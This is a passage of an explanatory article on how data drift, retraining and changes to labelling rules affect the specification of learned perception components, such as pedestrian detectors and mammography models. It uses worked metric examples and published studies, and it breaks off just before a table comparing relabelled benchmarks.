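# How data drift and retraining change the specification of deployed perception systems

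## What does it mean to specify a perception component learned from data?

A perception component is the part of a system that turns sensor data into classes, positions or scores that other parts use. In a car, it takes camera images, or echoes from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and outputs a list of objects. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a list in which each entry holds the object's class, height, width, distance from the car, a timestamp and a confidence level. The software that plans the car's path uses this list and does not receive the images. In breast screening, the component takes a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and outputs a score for how suspicious it looks.

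Engineers mostly build perception components with machine learning, by training a model to find patterns in examples that people have labelled. After release, streets, cameras and patients change, so the model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, which is called data drift. Makers also revise their instructions to annotators, and engineers retrain the model on newer data and ship the new version. Any of these changes can invalidate the specification, the full statement of what the component must do, even if nobody edits it.

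### Why nobody can write the rule

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, is based on the premise that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely and then check each stage of the design against the stage above. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which adapts the standard to machine learning, explains that programmers can implement "detect obstacles within 10 meters" with a suitable mix of sensors and signal processing, but not "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", because nobody has the complete set of conditions that make something a pedestrian. By the paper's weighted count, only about half of the standard's verification and testing methods remain usable when no specification exists.

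Dictionary definitions don't help much in specifying what a component should detect. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian, a person going on foot, and considers replacing "pedestrian" with "person" in the requirement. "Pedestrian" excludes someone in a wheelchair, while "person" includes the passengers behind a bus window. Both wordings are also in English, whereas the component receives roughly a million pixel values per image, and no one knows a formula over those values that is true exactly when a person is present.

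Engineers specify a learned perception component partly by example. They collect images, annotators draw boxes around the objects it should detect, and training finds a function that roughly reproduces the boxes. Annotators settle borderline cases by following their written instructions, and use their own judgement when the instructions do not cover a case.

### Six parts

A usable specification of a learned perception component has six parts: the task, the operational design domain, the labelling rules, the metric, the acceptance threshold, and the test data. The operational design domain is the stated conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. The acceptance threshold is the level of the metric that a model must reach before release. For example, a specification might require a detector to find at least 90% of pedestrians per frame (a single camera image) in stated conditions.

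Two published specifications have the same structure. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) uses a stop-sign detector to show how to apply a recent automotive document on AI safety.

| Part | Invented pedestrian detector | SMIRK, from Borg and colleagues | Stop signs, from Hawkins |
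|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the pedestrians in each frame | Recognise pedestrians on or near the road once radar puts a collision under 4 seconds away | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the right place |
| Operational design domain | City streets, day and night, up to 50 km/h | Rural single-lane road, clear day, up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian | UK roads, with listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, and hidden or damaged signs |
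| Labelling rules | A box around every person on foot within 50 m | Box holds the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger than the smallest such box in any dimension | Box holds the whole sign, even if something hides part of it |
| Metric | Sensitivity: the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector finds | Accuracy within 80 m; share missed within 50 m; several others | Mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and box placement |
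| Acceptance threshold | At least 90% | 93% accuracy; at most 7% missed | At least 0.90 |
| Test data | A fixed set of frames, with 80% of the pedestrians by day and 20% by night | Simulated images reserved for an independent test before release | Images from people outside the development team, with extra ones in extreme conditions |

The rows need to be read together. Suppose the invented detector finds 93% of pedestrians by day and 80% by night. On its test set, where 20% of the pedestrians appear at night, it scores 0.8 × 93 + 0.2 × 80 = 90.4% and meets the requirement of "at least 90%". If 40% appeared at night, it would score 87.8% and fail, although the model, the labels and the requirement would be the same. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) propose writing the mix of conditions into the requirement. Their example specifies 40%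 fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and sets required rates for each condition. The model must classify 90% of pedestrians correctly by day and 85% by night. This specification is less sensitive to changes in the mix, because good daytime results can no longer make up for poor results at night.

Hawkins's stop-sign detector has a different weakness, which is that a single figure of 0.90 has to represent several separate requirements. The vehicle-level analysis produced these requirements, which include detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres and placement within 1.2 metres. Hawkins says explicitly that someone must still show that the figure represents them all.

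### From the vehicle down to the data

Ideally every number in the table follows from something the whole vehicle must do. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derive their numbers this way in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They start from the requirement that the car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Assuming a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking on a damp road, they conclude that the car must decide 50 metres before the crossing, so the detector must identify people at that distance. (Braking at the assumed rate takes only about 25 metres. They do not explain the rest, which is presumably margin.) The next component ignores single-frame changes, so the detector may miss a person in one frame out of five. The detector must also locate each person to within 50 centimetres.

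The data requirements come with fewer reasons than the earlier ones. They call for images with a "sufficient" range of weather, pedestrians, distances, partly hidden people and sensor faults, but don't define what range would suffice. Borg and colleagues adapted this list for SMIRK, deliberately removed "sufficient", and required the complete range for several items instead. This was possible because their simulated world contained only eight kinds of pedestrian.

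Practitioners run into the same gap. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022 with 19 practitioners from five companies, recruited through the Swedish automotive industry. Every group discussed how to break down requirements. Participants could often derive a rough accuracy figure for the perception system from a vehicle function, but they found it much harder to derive from that figure how precisely an annotator must draw a box.

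Some of the trouble is organisational. One participant, who worked with system-level requirements, explained that the answer depends on how the software works, so the requirement passes to developers, who translate it into a need for data. Along the way "it is easy for things to get lost". Another participant said that the input space is so large that a single set of data requirements is hard to write for it. A third could measure image sharpness but found its effect on a model's performance "not at all linear", and a colleague warned that something slightly off upstream may degrade the entire system completely. This unclear relation between data quality and performance looks like the most fundamental reason. To derive a labelling precision from a tolerable number of missed pedestrians, an engineer would have to know how one depends on the other, which nobody yet knows.

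Participants also did not know in advance which classes they would need, so one team specified a great many as a precaution. Another interviewee described clients who provide precise, well-written accuracy requirements and then send data that make those requirements impossible to meet. Several participants expected their specifications to keep changing as they learned more.

The sample is small and came partly through the researchers' own contacts, so the reasons interviewees gave are stronger evidence than any percentages. Related work is consistent with these findings. Drawing on the same interviews, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues reported in *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) that companies lack good metrics for the variety in a dataset. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a notation for labelling requirements, and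 *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) treats the unfinished work as a debt.

Others have tried to close the gap by starting from vehicle-level safety requirements. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, offered a template for the argument linking these requirements to component performance in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, then worked through the whole derivation with numbers for a function that keeps a car in its motorway lane. They start from a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The car's estimated sideways position may therefore be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 frames in a row. Using a model of how errors persist from frame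 to frame, they convert this limit into a per-frame error below 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 97.3%. However, they adopt a requirement of 88.9% after weighing the calculated figure against other safeguards in the car and against validation results. They also derive a sensitivity above 0.910 and a precision (the share of reported lane markings that are real) above 0.995 from further limits on errors.

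This is a real advance on what the interviewees described, because the chain now reaches the model. But the step from 97.3% to 88.9% is a judgement, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave requirements on the dataset to future work. Unless someone has derived the make-up of the data from the safety goal, nobody can look up whether a change in the data matters to that goal once the system is deployed.

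### Kinds of drift

Write *x* for an input, such as a camera image, and *y* for the correct output, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Then p(x) describes how often each sort of image turns up, p(y) how often each class does, and p(y|x) how probable each answer is, given the image. They are tied together:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Data drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs, p(x), or of correct outputs, p(y). More night driving or a new camera shifts p(x). When only class frequencies change, p(y) shifts but p(x|y), the way each class looks, stays the same. For example, a car that moves from a suburb to a city centre meets more pedestrians, but they may look the same as those in the suburb. Concept drift is a change in which output is correct for a given input, and so a change in p(y|x). For example, a picture of a man on an electric scooter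 counted as "pedestrian" last year and counts as "rider" now.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that such a change can also alter p(y|x). Suppose pedestrians are four times as likely as other objects to produce a particular blurred shape. If 10% of candidate shapes are pedestrians, the odds that this one is a pedestrian are 4 × 1/9, a probability of 31%. If only 2% are, the odds fall to 4 × 1/49 and the probability to under 8%. The right answer for each picture is unchanged, so this is not concept drift in the sense used here, but a confidence score that was accurate before is now far too high.

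Papers define drift terms differently, so readers should check the definitions in each one. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies "concept drift" to any change in p(x,y). A competing scheme calls all such changes "dataset shift" and divides them into covariate shift for p(x), prior probability shift for p(y), and concept shift. Kuwajima and colleagues list three of these names as labels for the same gap between test data and operation. A vendor's "concept drift" monitor may therefore detect only that the images look different.

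### How a specification loses its force

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave requirements engineering a compact account of what a specification is for, which *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies to machine learning. Requirements R are what people want to be true in the world. The specification S is what the machine must do. Domain assumptions D are what holds in the world whatever the machine does. The specification is adequate if

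$$D, S \models R$$

that is, if the assumptions and the specification together guarantee the requirement. With a learned component one more claim has to hold, namely that the deployed model meets S, and the support for that claim is mostly test results. Change after deployment can attack this structure in three places.

An assumption in D can become false. Gauerhof and colleagues assume, to keep their scenario simple, that people cross the road only at the crossing. If the same car drives in a town where people cross anywhere, the detector may still meet its specification while the car fails to protect them. The day and night mix assumed for the invented detector can also become false.

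A term in S can change its meaning. According to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, Zave and Jackson call the informal explanation of what a basic term refers to a "designation". For a learned detector, the designation of "pedestrian" is in the labelling rules. If the makers start counting people on scooters as pedestrians, the requirement "find at least 90% of pedestrians" changes its meaning but not its wording. The requirement is then ambiguous unless everyone knows which rules apply, and a score of 92% from before the change is not comparable with 92% after it.

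The evidence can also stop applying to the model in use. Retraining produces a different function from images to boxes. The old test report remains true of the old model, but the specification is now unsupported for the new one, which is different from being false or unclear. A maker who retrains on images from a new city, labelled under revised rules, may cause all of these problems in one release.

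### What counts as a change

Engineers who accept everything so far can still disagree about whether drift changes the specification itself or only whether a model meets it. The distinction matters at any company that requires a full review when a specification changes but none when data is refreshed.

On one view, the specification is fixed. Zave, describing her 1997 paper with Jackson, insists that requirements concern only the environment. A detector that misses a pedestrian in the first snow of December therefore fails the same requirement that applied before the snow. The best argument for this view, from *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, is that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, including those nobody collected, whereas a training set is finite and may be unrepresentative. If the data defined the requirement, there would be no basis for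 calling the data wrong, and a detector developed without any images of wheelchair users could fully meet its specification even if it failed to detect them.

On the other view, the dataset is the working specification, so new data means a new specification. Kuwajima and colleagues, engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO, treat test data as the requirements specification and training data as the design specification. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) describes a dataset as, to some extent, an enumerated version of the high-level specification. The case for this view is strongest at release. A requirement to detect "at least 90% of pedestrians" can't be tested until someone decides which frames to count and what to label in them. Two teams with the same requirement but different test sets could reach opposite decisions about the same model without either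 making a mistake. Because no written rule covers the borderline cases, only the labelled examples show how they were decided.

The fixed view seems right about R and the dataset view right about S. What people want from the car outlasts any collection of images, but the score that decides a release depends on the labelling rules and the test data. Replacing either therefore creates a new specification, even if the new test set is only meant to reflect changes in the streets. Replacing the training data does not, because two models that learned from different images and pass the same test meet the same specification. This fits the division that Kuwajima and colleagues draw. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* goes further and allows the training set to complement the written items, because developers can use it to convey an intent they could not put into words. That is probably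 a fair description of practice, but it means that part of the intent may be in examples of a kind the test data doesn't cover, and later retraining can remove that part without lowering the score.

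## How can a specification fail when the model has not changed?

The invented pedestrian detector met its requirement with 20% of the pedestrians at night and failed it with 40%, although the model was the same. A slightly better version, with a sensitivity of 0.94 by day and 0.80 at night, has the same weakness. If *n* is the share of pedestrians who appear at night,

$$\text{sensitivity} = 0.94\,(1-n) + 0.80\,n = 0.94 - 0.14\,n$$

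When *n* is 20%, as in the test set, this version has a sensitivity of 0.912. That meets the requirement of 0.90, so the maker releases it. If *n* rises to 40% in winter, sensitivity drops to 0.884, below the requirement, but anyone who reruns the release test will still get 0.912.

By the same formula, the requirement fails once *n* passes about 29%, so a modest seasonal change could use up the maker's margin of 1.2 points.

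A change in how often positive cases occur affects other metrics. Consider a component with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of the negative cases. If 100 cases in 1,000 are positive, it flags 90 of them, along with 45 of the 900 negatives. Of the 135 flagged cases 90 are real, a precision of 67%. If only 10 in 1,000 are positive, it flags 9 of them and about 50 negatives, and precision falls to 15%. In general, with a share π of positive cases,

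$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

A requirement that at least 60% of alarms be real would hold in the first setting but fail badly in the second, while requirements on sensitivity or the false positive rate would hold in both. The choice of metric therefore partly determines which kinds of drift can make a specification fail. Mean average precision, the metric for Hawkins's stop-sign detector, is calculated from precision, so it could fall on roads with fewer stop signs even if the detector handled every sign as well as before.

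### Season and weather

Real detectors can degrade much more at night than the invented one. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of video from moving vehicles, and tested them on ACDC, a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Mean average precision fell by 50–63% at night, 19–35% in rain, 16–24% in snow and 0–3% in fog. The detector that did best on clear days found 55% of pedestrians on clear days and 36% at night.

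The headline figure for night is less reliable than it looks, because it gives four classes equal weight and the night images contain only 22 trucks. For pedestrians, with 829 examples, the loss was 35–49%. The test images also come from a different dataset, so the streets and cameras changed along with the weather. This probably mattered little, because the detectors performed almost as well as before on fog images from that same dataset. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoids the problem by using only BDD100K, and still reports a sharp fall in performance when a model trained on daytime images is tested on night images.

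*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) provides the closest real parallel to the mixture calculation. It kept one detector frozen and set its decision threshold, the score above which it reports an object, so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28–36% at night. If a detector already misses the full 20% by day, any night driving pushes its average miss rate over the limit.

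### New streets, cities and countries

A test set may not show how a model performs in new places if it consists of streets the model was trained on. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examines NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark for models that turn sensor data directly into a driving plan, and finds that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

They trained each model twice, once on the original data split and once on a split that keeps whole districts apart, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when their training drives had not passed through those places. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a street, lost 1.5 points. The difference was concentrated in places where one of the original training drives had passed.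 For the DiffusionDrive model, it was 6.9 points there and 0.7 elsewhere. The models had memorised streets well enough to predict road layout that no camera could see.

Poh and colleagues also left Pittsburgh out of the training data. Two models then lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in other cities. Löwens and colleagues had earlier removed Pittsburgh and found no drop, but they used a different model and partly computer-rendered scenes. It is still unclear whether the loss would persist on rendered scenes.

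These scores measure the quality of driving plans, so they are only indirect evidence about detection. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on Singapore scenes and measured a mean average precision of 10.2 out of 100 in Boston. Adding synthetic images in the style of Boston raised it only to 13.1. The low precision must be partly due to the size of the training set, which was less than half of the full dataset, and not only to the change of city.

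*Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison of 3D object detectors. A detector trained on one dataset reached an average precision of 17.9 on cars in another, while a detector trained on that second dataset reached 73.5. When the boxes were scored only as seen from above, the figures were 51.8 and 83.3. The transferred detector therefore seems to have found many of the cars but misjudged the height or vertical position of their boxes. This fits *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility* (2026), a survey that attributes performance losses between countries partly to differences in object size, sensors and layout.

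Some of the loss in any such comparison may come from the class labels rather than the images. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) notes that datasets name, split and merge classes differently, so a sensible answer can count as an error. A new country can also cause problems in the steps that follow perception. In *ScenePilot-4K* (2026), models trained only on data from countries with right-hand traffic still described scenes fairly well where people drive on the left, but their motion planning suffered more.

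### New kinds of object

A new kind of object may not affect the measured sensitivity, because the test set contains no examples of it. If delivery robots appear on the pavements, a detector without a class for them may call them pedestrians or ignore them, and the release test will give 0.912 either way. The component still meets its requirement for pedestrians, even though the car may fail to avoid a robot. Evidence on the size of this problem is limited. *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility* notes that few urban benchmarks report how many unknown objects a detector finds.

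A related problem arises when a familiar object suddenly looks different. *PaniCar* (2025) measures how the flashing lights of emergency vehicles make a detector's confidence swing. In one experiment, a phone filmed a Ford Fiesta with such lights from five metres away in the dark, at seven ISO (light sensitivity) settings. The confidence range narrowed as the ISO rose. The experiment used only one car and one phone, so it is little guide to how large the effect is on the road, but it does mean that an object can be harmless for one camera and troublesome for another.

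### Sensors and image processing

When a carmaker fits the same model to a taller car, every image the model receives changes, even if the streets stay the same. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, isolated this effect in simulation by rendering identical scenes through 14 camera layouts. Some of these differed from an eight-camera base layout only in rotation, position, field of view or number of cameras. Performance shifted substantially when a model was tested on a layout it had not been trained on, and the shift was strongly correlated with the geometric difference between the layouts.

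An ageing sensor can gradually cause a similar problem. A camera mount that has slipped by a few degrees resembles the rotated layout in this experiment, but the simulation does not include defects such as a scratched or clouded lens.

Replacing a camera need not reduce detection accuracy much. *UniISP* (2026) describes a method for processing images before detection. A version trained on Sony images scored 32.1 on low-light images from a Nikon camera, 2.1 points below a baseline trained on Nikon images.

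The image processing can also change while the camera stays the same. Software between the sensor and the detector adjusts brightness, colour and noise. *POS-ISP* (2026) reports that detection on dark images was consistently worse when they were processed with settings chosen for normally lit scenes than with settings chosen for them. Similarly, a software upgrade to a hospital's mammography machines can alter the images that a screening model receives.

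### Tesla's removal of radar

From 27 April 2021, Tesla built Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America without radar and relied on cameras for emergency braking and other functions. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, then removed four check marks from its web pages for cars built from that date. Claims Journal's *Consumer Reports Drops ‘Top Pick’ Rating for Tesla Model 3* (2021) lists them as forward collision warning, lane departure warning, crash imminent braking and dynamic brake support.

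Two private raters followed on 27 May. *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models* (Krisher, 2021) reports that Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status and that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) planned to withdraw its Top Safety Pick+ award. Transport Topics reported that cars with radar kept the IIHS award.

Nobody had shown that the new cars braked worse. Electrek pointed out that NHTSA gives check marks only for the production range of the vehicles tested, so cars without a mark might still have had the function. Tesla had warned buyers that some features might be limited or inactive at delivery. It also narrowed the operating conditions by capping Autosteer at 75 mph in cars without radar until May 2022, according to Electrek (2022).

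New tests restored most of the ratings. On 29 June 2021, IIHS published results for a newer Model 3, which it rated "superior" at avoiding other vehicles and "advanced" at avoiding pedestrians. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award* reports that the radar version had earned the same ratings and that both organisations reinstated their awards. NHTSA's website again listed lane departure warning that day, but not the other three functions. By December, after a software update, IIHS (2021) rated the camera-only Model 3 "superior" in both tests, while cars with radar remained "advanced" for pedestrians. The 2026 Model Y has since met all four of NHTSA's original criteria and four newer ones.

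Tesla changed the software along with the sensors, so these ratings don't show how a fixed model would perform without radar. The change did make the earlier test results inapplicable to the new cars, even though performance in the IIHS tests was the same. The new evidence is also limited, as IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model 3* page labels the pedestrian test "day". Kelley Blue Book reported in 2026 that NHTSA was investigating more than 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious driver-assistance function, over unreliable visibility in fog, dust and sun glare.

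### Mammograms from four countries

In a harsher example from medical imaging, nearly everything about the data changed at once. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) trained five models on one US collection of digitised film mammograms. They dropped one that had not learned the task properly and tested the other four, without retraining, on images from China, India and the United Kingdom.

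The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer image a higher score than a randomly chosen image without cancer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows ResNet-50, the best model on the US images, and Mammo-CLIP, which was pretrained on mammograms and their reports. The last column gives ResNet-50's sensitivity when it correctly clears 95% of the images without cancer.

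| Images | Number tested | Share with cancer | Type | AUC, ResNet-50 | AUC, Mammo-CLIP | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 714 | 40% | Digitised film | 0.867 | 0.847 | 47% |
| China | 1,032 | 70% | Digital | 0.568 | 0.612 | 12% |
| India | 509 | 23% | Mixed digital | 0.547 | 0.644 | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 322 | 16% | Digitised film | 0.630 | 0.669 | 14% |

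Across the four models and three countries, the AUC fell by 0.165 to 0.320. One model was no better than chance on the Chinese images. Mammo-CLIP did significantly better than ResNet-50 in China and India, but still far too poorly for clinical use.

The change in the share of cancers cannot explain these losses by itself, because the AUC compares cancers with non-cancers in pairs and does not depend on how many there are of each. The share does affect precision, the fraction of flagged images that are real cancers. By the frequency formula, ResNet-50's precision on the US images would be about 86%. Changing only the share of cancers to India's 23% would lower it to 74%. Using the sensitivity measured in India as well lowers it to 39%, so most of the fall comes from the model's poorer performance on the new images.

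The reason it performed worse is harder to establish, because the machines, the patients and the source of the labels all changed at once. All four models' performance fell least on the UK images, which are film scans like the training images. This fits the idea that imaging technology mattered, but the UK set is small and differs in other ways too.

The size of these losses also doesn't reliably predict how much other systems will lose. Gabbualoy and colleagues cite a New York University model whose AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.76 in Australia, and a review of 89 radiology studies with a median loss of only about 0.03.

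### When drift does no harm

An engineer who knows only that the inputs have changed cannot tell whether the specification still holds. Some models perform almost as well at a new site. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes a system for finding prostate cancer in MRI scans. On external data, its sensitivity fell from 96% to 95%, and the share of healthy cases it cleared fell from 68% to 67%. A shift towards easier conditions is also harmless. If only 10% of pedestrians appear at night, the invented detector's sensitivity rises to 0.926. A requirement on sensitivity also still holds if pedestrians become more or less common, provided that they look the same as before.

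A detector that reaches 0.90 in every condition will still reach 0.90 however the mix of those conditions changes, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest component.

A wide operational design domain does not provide this protection. "City streets, day and night" allows any share of night driving from zero to 100%, but the invented detector meets its requirement only up to 29%. The cars in the winter example never leave their stated conditions, so checking those conditions would raise no alarm. Adding fog and snow would allow more mixes without improving the detector in any of them. An overall setting can also hide a weak condition. When Taylor and colleagues used a single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand with a 20% limit on misses, the detector they tested missed 25% of objects in fog.

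Setting a required rate for each condition, as Kuwajima and colleagues propose, would catch that failure, but each condition is itself a mix of cases. Fog barely affected the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, yet it broke the limit set by Taylor and colleagues. The two groups used different measures, and the fog in their images may also have differed in density. Night likewise includes both lit avenues and unlit lanes. A specification is also unlikely to list the condition that made the most difference to the models in Poh and colleagues' experiment, which was whether a training drive had already passed along the street.

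## What happens when the labelling rules change?

A model's score can change even when the model and the test images stay the same, because the score also depends on how people label the images. Annotators follow written instructions to produce these labels, called the ground truth. If a maker revises the instructions, a detector with identical outputs can pass the release test one month and fail it the next.

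### What labelling rules contain

Labelling rules tell annotators what to mark, how to mark it and which class name to give it. For pedestrians, they have to settle at least the following:

- who counts as a pedestrian, for instance whether someone on a scooter does
- whether a box encloses only the visible part of a person or also the part behind a parked car, which the annotator has to guess
- how small a person can appear, or how much of them something can hide, before annotators leave them out
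- whether a crowd gets one box per person or one box for the whole group

Some datasets also mark regions to ignore, where a detection counts neither for nor against the detector.

Driving datasets label the same objects differently. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares lists of 8 classes from Cityscapes, 3 from Waymo and 24 from nuImages. Cityscapes labels a cyclist and the bicycle separately, whereas Waymo and nuImages label the two as one object but give it different class names. Waymo's "vehicle" covers five Cityscapes classes and nine nuImages classes, but some classes only partly overlap. For example, the nuImages class "police vehicle" includes police cars and police motorcycles, which Cityscapes labels "car" and "motorcycle".

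Labelling rules need to cover more than ordinary cases, so the template in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* has separate entries for standard cases, edge cases and exceptions. Exceptions specify how annotators should handle material outside the operational design domain. The paper's examples of difficult cases include the reflection of a pedestrian.

### Two small revisions

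Suppose a detector finds 920 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set. The maker then decides that people on scooters count as pedestrians. The same images contain 60 of them, and the detector had already reported 15. Its sensitivity changes as follows:

$$\frac{920}{1000} = 92.0\% \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \frac{920 + 15}{1000 + 60} = 88.2\%$$

With an acceptance threshold of 90%, the detector now fails. To stay at 90%, it would have needed to report 34 of the 60 riders.

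Precision moves in the opposite direction. If the detector reported 1,000 objects, 920 were correct under the old rule, and the 15 riders were among the 80 false alarms. Under the new rule, 935 are correct, so precision rises from 92.0% to 93.5%. A revision can also make an unchanged detector look better. If the maker instead tells annotators to skip very small figures, and this removes 100 pedestrians, 50 of whom the detector had found, sensitivity rises to 870 out of 900, or 96.7%.

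The shape of the boxes matters too. Engineers usually count an object as found if the detector's box overlaps the annotator's box by enough. They measure this by intersection over union, the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. Take a pedestrian whose legs are behind a parked car. The visible part is 100 pixels high, and the whole person would be 170 pixels high and equally wide. A detector trained on visible-part boxes draws the smaller box perfectly, but the new rule asks for the whole person:

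$$\text{intersection over union} = \frac{100\,w}{170\,w} = 0.59$$

The width *w* cancels, so the overlap equals the visible share of the person. The box passes if the test requires an overlap of 0.5, but at 0.7 it fails and counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false detection. A common version of mean average precision averages over ten required overlaps, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and this box would pass only the first two. The revision therefore lowers scores for partly hidden people without affecting scores for people who are fully visible.

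### Splitting and merging classes

*Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of revised class lists. It starts from two driving datasets whose makers had handled a revision differently. Argoverse's makers split "bus" into finer classes, including "school bus", and labelled new images with the new list, while Mapillary's makers relabelled their existing images from scratch.

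Mapillary's label list grew from 66 classes in 2017 to 124 in 2021. Lin and colleagues often give the 2021 figure as 116 because they evaluate on only 116 of the 124 classes. Some of the growth came from splitting existing classes, such as "sidewalk" into "sidewalk" and "driveway". *CLEO* (Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024) reports that "billboard" became several classes for advertisements, information signs and shop signs, and that traffic islands previously had no label of their own.

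Splitting a class does little harm to comparisons with earlier results, since anyone can add the new classes back together. Merging classes, however, loses information. Lin and colleagues give the example of "child" and "police officer" merging into "special subject", after which nobody could calculate a sensitivity for children from the new labels alone. They found that merges happened quite often in the Mapillary revision.

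Scores on the old and new class lists are not comparable. In one experiment, a model scored 37.0 on the 66 old classes, and its successor, trained further on new labels, scored 30.4 on the 116 new ones. Each score is the overlap between predicted and labelled areas, averaged over classes. The successor had a harder task, with more and rarer classes, so its lower score does not necessarily mean it was worse.

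Lin and colleagues mainly studied how to spend a fixed labelling budget after a revision. They simulated a revision with iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. The old labels named one of 123 orders and the new labels one of 810 species, with 50,000 training images for each period. The table gives the accuracy of species classification, averaged over species.

| What the final model learned from | Accuracy |
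|---|---|
| Old images with new labels | 71.26% |
| New images with new labels | 73.64% |
| New images with new labels, plus old images with old labels | 82.98% |
| The same, also using the known links between orders and species | 84.34% |
| All 100,000 images with new labels | 84.51% |

Labelling new images was slightly better than relabelling old ones. Keeping the old labels and specifying in training how they relate to the new ones gave a far larger gain. This method came within 0.2 points of relabelling everything, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

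Lin and colleagues conclude that one should always label new data, which is stronger than their results support. In single runs with 9,000 Mapillary images per period, relabelling the old images gave a score of 35.0. Labelling new ones gave 34.1, or 35.7 when the old labels were also used in training. The comparison assumes that both options cost the same per image and leaves out the cost of collecting new images. Biological classification is also an unusually easy case, because every species belongs to exactly one order. On Mapillary, where some classes were merged, using the links between old and new classes did not improve on plain joint training.

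Muralidhara and colleagues object that the method needs all the old data, which a maker may not have. They work on the harder problem of teaching a model the new classes without the old images. Lin and colleagues had already argued that storing data costs little compared with annotating it. That seems right for a carmaker, but perhaps not for a hospital that has to delete patient images.

This advice applies to training data but not to test sets, because a single score can't be correct under two kinds of labels, even though a model can learn from both. In these experiments, every model that had to learn the new classes was tested on data labelled entirely with the new list.

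### Converting labels automatically

Kennerley and colleagues offer a way to reuse old training data without relabelling it by hand. They train a separate detector on each dataset so that it learns that dataset's labelling rules. Each detector then labels the images in the other datasets according to the rules it learned. Another model combines these predicted labels with the original human labels to produce labels that follow the rules of one chosen target dataset.

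With 3,000 images from each dataset, adding the converted labels raised average precision from 55.2 to 59.6 on Cityscapes, from 39.2 to 41.5 on nuImages and from 44.6 to 47.9 on Waymo. Labels guessed without using the human ones raised it less, to 56.9, 40.6 and 45.6 respectively. Human labels made under the wrong rules therefore still contain useful information.

The method cannot add a class to the target list. A maker who wants scooter riders to count as pedestrians must have annotators label some images under the new rule before the method can convert the labels on the rest. Using converted labels for a release test would be risky because the maker would be scoring one model against another model's predictions.

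### Four benchmarks with new labels

The largest measurement of the effect on scores comes from Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They had annotators relabel images from two sets of street scenes, Cityscapes and KITTI, and two sets of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. Annotators first marked every object they could find, including doubtful ones. Other annotators drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then voted on each object's class. The table compares the old and new labels and gives the mean average precision under each for RT-DETR, which was trained on the original labels, and Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description.

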